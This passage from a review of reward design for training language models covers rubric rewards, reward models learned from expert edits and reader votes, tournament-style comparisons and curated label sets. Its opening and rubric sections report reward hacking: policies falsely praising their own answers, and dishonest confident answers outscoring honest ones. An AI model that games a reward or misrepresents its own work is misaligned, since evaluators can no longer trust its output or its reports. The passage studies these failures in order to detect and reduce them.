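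Exploitation that started late in training wasn't necessarily less damaging. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark with an LLM judge could miss the problem entirely. On Arena-Hard, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias.

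Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the two parts of the reward. It found all six cases, estimating the start to within 16 steps in five of them and 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six.

Self-praise can also emerge without being planted. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then applied reinforcement learning with a rubric reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers to science questions for claims such as having met the rubric. One answer to a statistical physics problem described the derivation it supposedly contained, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and received full marks.

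The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to reward such claims. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy had first been trained by writing its own answers while the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied a target probability for each next token. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both policies had the same rubric and judge, so how badly a policy exploits a reward also depends on what it learned beforehand.

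### Attempts at repair

Combining several inexpensive judges might reduce verifier errors as much as using one good judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that averaging judges' scores did no better than using the best individual judge. Giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed beat every individual judge on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

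#### Rubric Dropout

Many rubrics contain the same general criteria, such as being well organised. A policy can earn credit for these by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that such habits earn reward less reliably. GRPO compares the scores of the 16 answers to each question, so all 16 are graded on the same reduced rubric.

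They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. These are the results for a policy with eight billion parameters:

| Test and training | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
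| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a much better policy (67.5) than dropout gave late in training (57.4). Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell that the peak has passed.

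Some of the smaller gains may be noise. Yang, Guo and colleagues report a gain in medicine from 23.2 to 26.2 for a policy with four billion parameters, but the policy scored 23.1 when they repeated the run with the same dropout setting. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from a single run.

Dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly less well than dropping none. A simplified version of Tyagi and colleagues' method, which shifts weight towards criteria the policy can still learn from, also did slightly worse. This method may concentrate weight on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

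Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If two criteria are near-duplicates, dropping half the rubric at random removes both only about a quarter of the time, while dropping near-duplicates together removes both half the time. Dropping them together added between 0.8 and 2.2 points in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, two pairs of runs gave opposite results. Neither method can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

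#### RubricArmor

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, uses a language model to write an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric but fail the task. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria, and the change is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves. The cycle runs up to seven times.

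In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics with no repair. Repair added few criteria, raising the average number on one benchmark from 4.36 to 4.66. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style.

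The experiments don't establish how much hacking the repairs prevented, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues never tracked the training reward against a stronger judge, and they call their evidence indirect. One model also serves as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so a fault it can't recognise will survive every round. Each repair covers a fault that somebody has already thought of, so an answer that passes the check on the location of Paris could still get the population wrong. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured exploitability directly in *PReMISE* and found that repairing rubrics reduced the share of exploit answers with high scores from 46.4% to 36.0%.

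#### ImpossibleRubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests rubrics with 169 tasks, each calling for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, even though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug has no effect. An attacker that gave this answer scored 100, while an honest answer explaining the missing evidence scored 36.

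Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The attacker's dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of them, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence made their rubrics less exploitable on the hard tasks, but only lowered the rates to between 22% and 49%. Rubrics based on the benchmark's own list of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because the same list decides what counts as dishonest.

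These rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Claude Opus 5 found exploitation in 33.3% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66.7% and GPT-5.6-sol in 75.6%.

The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training can't. When Qin and colleagues replaced the attacker with a model that answered each question five times, the rubric never selected a dishonest answer when an honest one was available. But that test covered only 13 questions, and choosing the best of five answers is a far weaker search than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

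## Judging stories by comparison and expert edits

Adding a criterion can fix a rubric that lacks a factual check, such as where Paris is. Fiction is harder to score this way. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Zou and Xu's argument that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while good creative work can have value that the evaluator never anticipated. Readers can say which of two stories they prefer, or fix a sentence that grates, without a list of criteria. Researchers have built rewards for fiction from both comparisons and edits, but this leaves open whose judgement to use when good readers disagree.

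### Learning from edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a reward model on LAMP, a collection of paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers then edited. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, and the writers made about eight edits to each, such as cutting clichés and redundant phrases. LAMP also includes quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

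A reader's choice is easier to interpret between a story and its edited version than between two separate stories, which may differ in plot, tone and length. In LAMP, the content stays much the same, so the two versions differ mostly in what the expert thought was wrong. But a model trained on edits learns about faults in prose and very little about whether the story was worth telling.

LAMP has 1,282 pairs, 1,000 of them for training. Each training pair becomes four examples. In two, the model sees both versions, once in each order, and picks the better one. In the other two, it sees a single version and scores it. The best model trained on these 4,000 examples, the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), beat versions built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Gao and colleagues' reward models had barely beaten chance with fewer than 2,000 comparisons. The two experiments differ in too many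 ways to compare directly, but WQRM's success with 1,000 pairs is what one would expect if an edit carries more information than a choice.

On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five collections, WQRM picked the preferred text 74.3% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o without training for the task and 64.3% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These figures give each collection equal weight, though the collections differ greatly in size. If every judgement counts equally, WQRM's accuracy is 70%.

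One collection, Synthetic Mirror, also strongly affects the comparison. It pairs human writing with machine writing, and the experts' labels favour the human writing. WQRM scored 99.8% there, but a commercial AI detector scored 100%, so a model can pass this part by recognising machine prose. GPT-4o scored 7.5%, so it nearly always chose the machine's text. Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%, which cuts WQRM's lead from ten points to about four.

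Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on new writing. They took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and a Llama model, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. For each draft, they generated 20 revisions with a model trained on the experts' edits and selected the one with the highest WQRM score. Nine experienced writers, recruited through leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, then ranked the draft, a random revision and the selected revision. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. Since a random revision was only slightly better than the draft, most of the improvement came from the selection.

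Overall, the writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. Individual writers agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but agreement reached 80% when the gap was above three points.

So a small gap in WQRM's scores correctly indicates doubt, but GRPO would discard that information by rescaling small differences to match large ones. Choosing the best of 20 is also a mild test of a reward, since it corresponds to a KL distance of about 2 under the formula for best-of-n sampling. Nobody in this study trained a policy against WQRM for hundreds of steps.

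### Learning from votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gathered far more judgements, without paying for any, from a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as the preferred story.

Votes also reflect timing and luck, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and their vote totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the story posted later, since it had less time to collect votes. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on about a million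 pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually just chose the longer story.

Untrained LLM judges did moderately well at predicting the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at 73%, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% and 71%, and a Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 58%. Training a Llama model of the same size on the votes produced 78%. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to write out their reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. (All of the untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.)

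These judges had an easier task than GPT-4o did on Synthetic Mirror. People wrote both stories in every pair, so a preference for machine-written prose couldn't bias the judgments.

In training, a reward model has to score machine-written stories, and the evidence for LitBench is weaker on these. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the story picked as best 56.4% of the time. That is better than chance, but if the reward tracks quality, readers should find the best and worst of 64 stories fairly easy to tell apart.

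Fein and colleagues also ran their model on the five collections that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the human judges.

| Collection | Texts compared | Judges | WQRM (edits) | LitBench (votes) | o3 (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | Experts | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Art or Artifice | AI, some human | Experts | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 |
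| LAMP | AI drafts and edits | Experts | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | Human only | Experts | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| LM Arena | AI only | Crowd | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 |

The vote-trained model fails on the collections that contain machine writing, which was absent from its training data. But on Style Mimic, which pairs work by award-winning authors with imitations by MFA students, it matches the experts' judgments as often as WQRM does. Unfamiliar text therefore explains its failures at least as well as a difference in taste between Reddit voters and expert writers. WQRM performs at chance on the one collection that ordinary users judged.

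### Scoring by matches

A developer without thousands of votes or edits can ask an LLM judge for a score out of ten, but the scores tend to bunch together as the policy improves. In one example from *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the scores in a group were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same answer again, the score changed about as much as scores differed between answers.

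*Tournament Style RL*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, replaces the mark with a series of matches:

1. Before training, the researchers gather a small set of reference answers that range in quality, and rank them.
2. During training, an automatic judge compares each new answer with every reference.
3. The reward is the share of these matches that the new answer wins.

The references stay the same, so a 60% win rate means much the same late in training as at the start. They must vary in quality, because if all of them were weak, every new answer would win every match and get the same reward.

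An invented example shows why comparing stories with references can be steadier than scoring them. Suppose the policy writes four stories, numbered 1 to 4 from worst to best. They are so close in quality that a judge using whole numbers would give each an 8, but it makes one mistake and gives story 1 a 9. Compared with ten references, the stories should win 4, 5, 6 and 7 matches, but the judge again makes one mistake and gives story 1 a match it should have lost.

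| Story | Mark with one slip | Advantage | Matches won with one slip | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 9 | +1.73 | 5 of 10 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.58 | 5 of 10 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.58 | 6 of 10 | +0.30 |
| 4 (best) | 8 | −0.58 | 7 of 10 | +1.51 |

A single judging mistake makes training push towards the worst story and away from the best when stories are given marks, but it only produces a tie for last place when they are compared in matches.

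The comparison is a little unfair, because the matches took 40 judgements and the marks took four. But averaging ten marks per story might not help. If the judge gave the worst story one 9 and every other mark was an 8, the worst story would average 8.1 and the others 8.0, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn that tenth of a point back into +1.73. The main problem is that whole marks can't separate the stories. A finer scale, such as the probability-weighted grades that Liu and colleagues used, would fix some of this. Matches would still have one advantage, because a judge that reads two stories together applies the same standard to both, even if its standard drifts between calls.

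*UniCreative* (2026) also credits comparisons with removing the effect of prompt difficulty, but GRPO already does this by subtracting the group's mean reward.

Matches don't remove a judge's consistent biases, such as a preference for long stories, and the order of the two texts can also sway the judge. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored pairs of texts and gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues run every match in both orders for this reason.

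Tournament Style RL targets stories, jokes, supportive advice and web design. It reports clearly better results than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

ArenaRL tests a related method, in which the policy's answers compete with each other. The policy writes eight answers, one of them by always choosing the most likely next token. Comparing the other seven with that one gives a provisional order, and a knockout tournament of seven more matches decides the final ranking. The winner gets a reward of 1, the last answer gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced. On travel planning, this did almost as well as playing all 28 possible matches (a win rate of 32.5% compared with 32.9%).

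On three writing benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 80.3 after training with ArenaRL, compared with 73.6 after GRPO with scores from the same judge and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. Language models also graded the benchmarks, so the result needs support from human readers. The judge saw the policy's reasoning in the tournament but only the answer when scoring, which may account for some of the gain. A tournament also always produces a winner and a loser, even when all eight stories are equally good.

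#### Which answer to compare with

A fixed set of references can become too easy to beat as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues avoid this by picking one answer at random from each group the policy generates and using it as the reference. Each other answer earns 1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. The reference improves along with the policy, but the rewards depend on which answer is picked. If it is the best in the group, the second-best earns −1, the same as the worst.

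They were motivated by seeing policies trained against ordinary reward models end their stories with long explanations of how well they had met the request, even when they hadn't. This resembles the self-praise that rubric-trained policies learned, and Jia and colleagues report that pairwise training was less prone to it.

The Chinese company StepFun used pairwise rewards to train a released model with 196 billion parameters. Its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes a judge that compares a new answer with a fixed reference in written reasoning, then outputs a confidence that the new answer wins. A Bradley-Terry formula turns this confidence into a win rate, which serves as the reward. One reference is enough to produce graded rewards because the judge outputs a confidence, not just a verdict.

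As safeguards, StepFun lowered the judge's confidence in long answers and gave no reward to answers with invented citations or overconfident claims. While training the judge, StepFun also used a second model to catch cases where the judge reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. This check improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. StepFun's figures measure the effect of the check, but not of the pairwise format itself.

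### Do readers agree?

Comparisons make each judgement more consistent, but readers can still prefer different stories. Studies have found very different levels of agreement between readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reader favoured the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them in only 37% of overall verdicts. An analysis of each reader's choices suggested that they weighted the same qualities differently, which looks more like a difference in taste than carelessness.

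By contrast, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, who found extremely high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. The range of quality probably explains much of the difference. Teenagers' work runs from clumsy to accomplished, whereas two strong language models write stories of similar quality, so the choice between them depends on taste. The same applies to a policy in training, since its 16 answers to a prompt all come from the same model.

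Training the readers also produces some of their agreement. The 11 expert annotators for *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, took an eight-hour course in which they discussed their disagreements over practice examples. OpenAI's labellers had also learned to judge summaries as the researchers did. Such training makes labels more consistent by teaching a single standard that someone has to choose.

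The best evidence on experts and ordinary readers comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). MFA-trained writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

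| Writing quality | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose prompted AI over human | about 27% | about 57% |
| Agreement within the group | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose fine-tuned AI over human | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group | 0.67 | 0.12 |

(The two approximate figures come from the study's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. These divide the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one, so each is the square of the ordinary odds.)

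Experts and general readers gave opposite verdicts on AI models that had only received instructions and examples, but both preferred the AI after the researchers had fine-tuned it on an author's complete works. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés typical of AI prose, and the experts had been penalising passages that a detector could identify as AI. Part of the disagreement was therefore about the mannerisms of language models, though general readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin after fine-tuning.

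*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same division in earlier research. Average readers rated AI writing above human writing in two studies, while literary experts preferred professional writers in two others. Those studies also used different writers and models, so the type of reader can't explain all of the difference in results. In the paper's own analysis, individual readers' preferences form clusters that correlate strongly with expertise.

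### What an average does

Suppose half of a story's readers love spare prose and half love ornate prose. They rate three stories out of ten:

| Story | Readers who like spare prose | Readers who like ornate prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Ornate | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |
| In between | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Suppose half the readers prefer ornate prose and half prefer spare prose, and they judge an ornate story, a spare one and one in between. If the reward is the average mark, training favours the middle story, even though it is no reader's first choice. If readers compare the stories in pairs instead, the vote on every pair splits evenly. For example, the readers who like ornate prose prefer the middle story to the spare one, and the rest prefer the spare one. Bradley-Terry then gives all three stories the same score, so what the policy learns depends on anything else that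 shifts a few votes, such as length or a neat ending.

A slight majority is enough to change the outcome. If 60% of readers like spare prose, the spare story wins both its matches by 60 to 40. Its score is only slightly higher, but GRPO amplifies small differences, so training keeps pushing the policy towards spare prose unless something else stops it. The policy then rarely writes what the other 40% of readers enjoy.

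An average can also be a poor description of most people in it. *SlopBench* (2026) reports that Garbacea and colleagues ranked language models separately for each of 115 voters on a chatbot comparison site. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, but 0.43 with the Elo rating system. A result that depends so much on the method can't be a pure measure of taste, though even 0.43 leaves a lot of individual variation.

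### Choosing whose taste to reward

The simplest option is to choose one judge, or one kind of judge, and state the choice. WQRM uses trained writers, and Ye and Benton use a single language model as the expert for their stories. Judges who tend to agree also require fewer votes. If every pair split readers as the prompted AI passages did, a majority vote of 11 MFA-trained readers would match their group's preference 95% of the time, while the same certainty about general readers would take about 135 votes. However, a reward built on the experts' taste would have steered a policy away from passages that most general readers liked.

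Averaging readers' preferences suits a product that writes in one style for everybody, and Reddit votes provide such an average almost free. But LitBench's votes reflect the tastes of a particular group of readers. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of its story pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline, so a policy trained on these votes would probably write many twists and punchlines. An average is also easier to defend when readers' tastes differ at random than when readers split into groups with different tastes, and a developer can tell which is true only by recording who cast each vote.

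To keep conflicting tastes separate, a developer could train one reward model for readers who like spare prose and another for those who like ornate prose, then let users choose. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) examines the same choice between shared and separate judges for product ideas, and treats disagreement among experts as a structural part of creative evaluation. But each additional group needs its own labels. Dividing LAMP's 1,000 training pairs among four groups would leave 250 for each, and a reader whose taste falls between two groups would still get a reward model trained for other readers.

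## Small sets of carefully checked labels

Separate reward models for different tastes are practical only if each can be trained with few labels. Training WQRM took only 1,000 edited paragraphs, so the number of labels may matter less than how people produce each one.

### HelpSteer2: discarding half the ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set of 10,681 prompts with two answers each, which NVIDIA released in June 2024. Most of the prompts came from a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. The researchers removed prompts containing code because the annotators weren't programmers.

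About 1,000 annotators marked the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, under these rules:

- At least three people marked each answer, and each person marked both answers to a prompt one after the other.
- If their helpfulness marks differed by more than two points, two more people marked the answer.
- The researchers kept only the three sets of marks that agreed best.
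- At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor, Scale AI, removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others.
- The researchers dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness marks for either answer still differed by more than two points.

About half of the annotations failed one of these checks. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones.

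Some of that rise comes from the selection itself. Any five marks between 0 and 4 include three that lie within two points of each other. If five people mark an answer 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the closest three are either 0, 0 and 2 or 2, 4 and 4, so a sharp division is recorded as fairly close agreement on one side.

A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), published the same annotators' comparisons of the two answers to each prompt. Agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after keeping only the three most similar comparisons for each prompt and dropping prompts where the comparisons varied widely, without any annotator changing a judgement. Like the consensus filter in *RLBFF*, this selection suits factual questions better than short stories.

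The resulting reward models were much better at one difficult test. RewardBench, the 2024 predecessor of RewardBench 2, uses pairs of answers. In its Chat part, one answer is good and the other bad. In Chat-Hard, both are good and one is better. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three other public sets (accuracy in percent):

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Older preference tests |
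|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| HelpSteer, NVIDIA's earlier set | 93.3 | 59.7 | 67.7 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 94.4 | 54.6 | 68.8 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the other three models had learned little about telling a good answer from a better one. The model trained on HH-RLHF did worst, though that set has about ten times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2. Any of the four sets was good enough for the easy pairs, but the hard pairs are more like the ones a reward model has to rank in training.

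The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of careful labelling. HelpSteer is the closest comparison, because its annotators rated the same five qualities and only one person rated each answer, but weaker models wrote its answers. HelpSteer2 also came last, by a small margin, on RewardBench's optional collection of older preference tests.

These are results from 2024, and later work has overtaken them. By October of that year, a reward model from the Chinese company Skywork AI scored 91.4% on Chat-Hard. RewardBench 2 has since replaced the original test with harder material, on which older reward models score about 20 points lower. The data set has aged too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on each of 39 public data sets and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. HelpSteer2 reached 63.6, NVIDIA's newer HelpSteer3 reached 68.2, and the best set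 reached 69.4. (The test may be hard on HelpSteer2. It used the Bradley-Terry loss, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had found that ratings work poorly when developers convert them into comparisons.)

Pooling all the public sets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best one alone.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: a few labels that guide millions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI wanted to get more out of this public material. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers with labels of very uneven quality, and used a much smaller number of human labels to separate the good labels from the bad.

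The first stage involves people and runs for eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair, noting the kind of task, how objective and how controversial it is, and what a good answer should contain.
2. Annotators check some of the pairs with the help of these notes. They may use search engines and chatbots, but they make the final decision. The researchers call the results gold labels.
3. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, then test it on the gold labels.
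4. A program searches the unchecked pairs for ones that resemble the reward model's mistakes. It fetches eight pairs for each mistake, and fewer for a correct but hesitant choice. If the reward model gave the right answer a probability of 0.7, the program fetches three (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up).
5. Several language models label the fetched pairs and combine their verdicts. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs as examples.

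The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The researchers train another reward model on the gold labels alone. They keep a pair if its original label agrees with this model and also with either the best reward model from the first stage or the LLM judges. In all, they keep 26 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is less than half a percent of the final data. This total is still about ten times the number of prompts in HelpSteer2.

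#### Separating the checking from the quantity

When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs, the reward model did no better than the one they had started with. They also repeated the eight rounds of the first stage without human labels, using only language models and the reward model for filtering. The table gives average benchmark scores after the eighth round.

| Training data | No human guidance | Human guidance |
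|---|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 72.2 | – |
| Filtered pairs | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered pairs, plus rejected pairs with the label reversed | 74.5 | 83.0 |

In the last row, reversing rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and 0.3 without it. Reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong, so the automatic filter on its own was apparently poor at finding wrong labels.

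A further test suggests that how a person arrives at a label matters more than whether a person gives it. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Labels made with the notes on each pair raised it to 72.1, and labels from the full procedure, with search engines and chatbots, raised it to 74.2. Each condition used a different batch of pairs, and the choice of batch alone could shift the score by up to 0.6, so the unaided labels may have added nothing. An annotator who looks up a date or runs the code adds information that neither the reward model nor a quick reader has.

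The researchers also trained policies, which is a better test of a reward than accuracy on fixed pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.0 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 49.0 after training with Skywork's older and larger reward model, and 52.3 after training with the new one. Language models graded those benchmarks, and they may share preferences with the reward models.

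There is much less evidence for subjective tasks. Creative writing makes up 4.1% of the data, and about three quarters of the pairs concern objective questions. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. In early experiments, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial features such as text formatting. Annotators can check which of two answers is factually correct, but they have no facts to check when readers prefer different endings to a story.

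### Investors' judgement at Bridgewater

Expert judgement is scarcer still when it belongs to one company. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a project by the hedge fund and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that sells a model-training service called Tinker. They published it in June 2026. The aim was to sort the documents that reach an investor each day, using six tasks:

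- decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates
- decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- decide whether a research document is all standard text or also contains original analysis, and find the last page of that analysis
- find where the standard text begins in a document
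- find where the standard text begins in an email

In one example, an article about President Trump insisting on owning Greenland is irrelevant to US markets, while one about share prices falling after a threat of tariffs on China is relevant. Only the first three tasks require this kind of judgement. Finding boilerplate is closer to clerical work, but it contributes much of the average accuracy.

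#### Sending only the doubtful labels to experts

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not investors. Models trained on them did badly, and many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and then tested it on the same examples. Where the model's answer differed from the label, an investor decided which was right. When a model can't reproduce a label from its own training data, the example is probably difficult or mislabelled.

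This method catches isolated mistakes better than consistent ones. Bridgewater's investors consider articles about small stock-market flotations financially relevant but uninteresting. If the vendor's workers marked all of them as interesting, a model would learn to do the same, so no investor would see those labels. The post doesn't give the number of labels that investors checked or explain what happened when two investors disagreed, so other developers can't use it to estimate how many expert labels they would need.

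(In August 2026, Bridgewater (2026) published a separate warning about unchecked labels. In a mathematics data set full of supposedly wrong answers, 16% were right. Training on answers that really were all wrong left a model's accuracy 9% lower than training on correct ones.)

#### What produced the gain

Once each document has a label, the expert's judgement can serve as an answer key, and reinforcement learning can proceed much as it does in mathematics. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with GRPO on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and made three changes. They drew each batch from a single task, rotating through the six. They switched to CISPO, a version of the update that limits the weight of any one token, with different limits for increases and decreases. They also penalised the policy for drifting from a "teacher", an earlier copy of the model. Every 20 steps, the current model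 became the new teacher if it had the best validation score so far.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a one-line prompt for each task | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with instructions from experts | 78.2% |
| Trained Qwen, full recipe | 84.7% |
| – with the tasks mixed in each batch | 72.2% |
| – without CISPO | 74.6% |
| – without a teacher | 72.4% |
| – with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

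The trained model made 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, the best of the five frontier models tested (15.3% compared with 21.8%), and cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

Su, Zhu and colleagues credit the expert investors' labels for the result, but the table is more direct evidence for the training recipe. When any one of the three changes was left out, a model trained on the same labels did worse than GPT-5.5. The researchers don't report a run of the full recipe on the vendor's original labels, which would show how much the investors' corrections helped.

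They also argue that much of an investor's judgement is too hard to put into words for a prompt. That may explain why GPT-5.5 still scored a few points below the trained model, but written instructions improved its score by nearly 30 points. The one-line prompts probably left out basic facts about what Bridgewater wanted.

Both firms gain from the conclusion. Thinking Machines sells the service that the post recommends, and Bridgewater runs a fund that relies on machine learning (Fortune, 2024), so it benefits from a reputation for having better models than its rivals. The Decoder points out that the figures come from the firms' internal evaluation. The newest model in the comparison dates from May 2026, and outsiders cannot run the test on later models without the investors' labels.

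### Fifteen labels, and how many are enough to measure

Developers often have only a few dozen labels and use them to adjust an LLM judge's instructions until it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case where this went wrong. The judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories scored by senior engineers, it gave the same score as the engineers 80% of the time. On the full benchmark of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched the reference score 51.9% of the time.

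The judge matched 12 of the original 15 and 28 of the 54 in the full benchmark. The 54 include the original 15, so the drop on new material was larger than the drop between those two scores. If the judge matched the same 12 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

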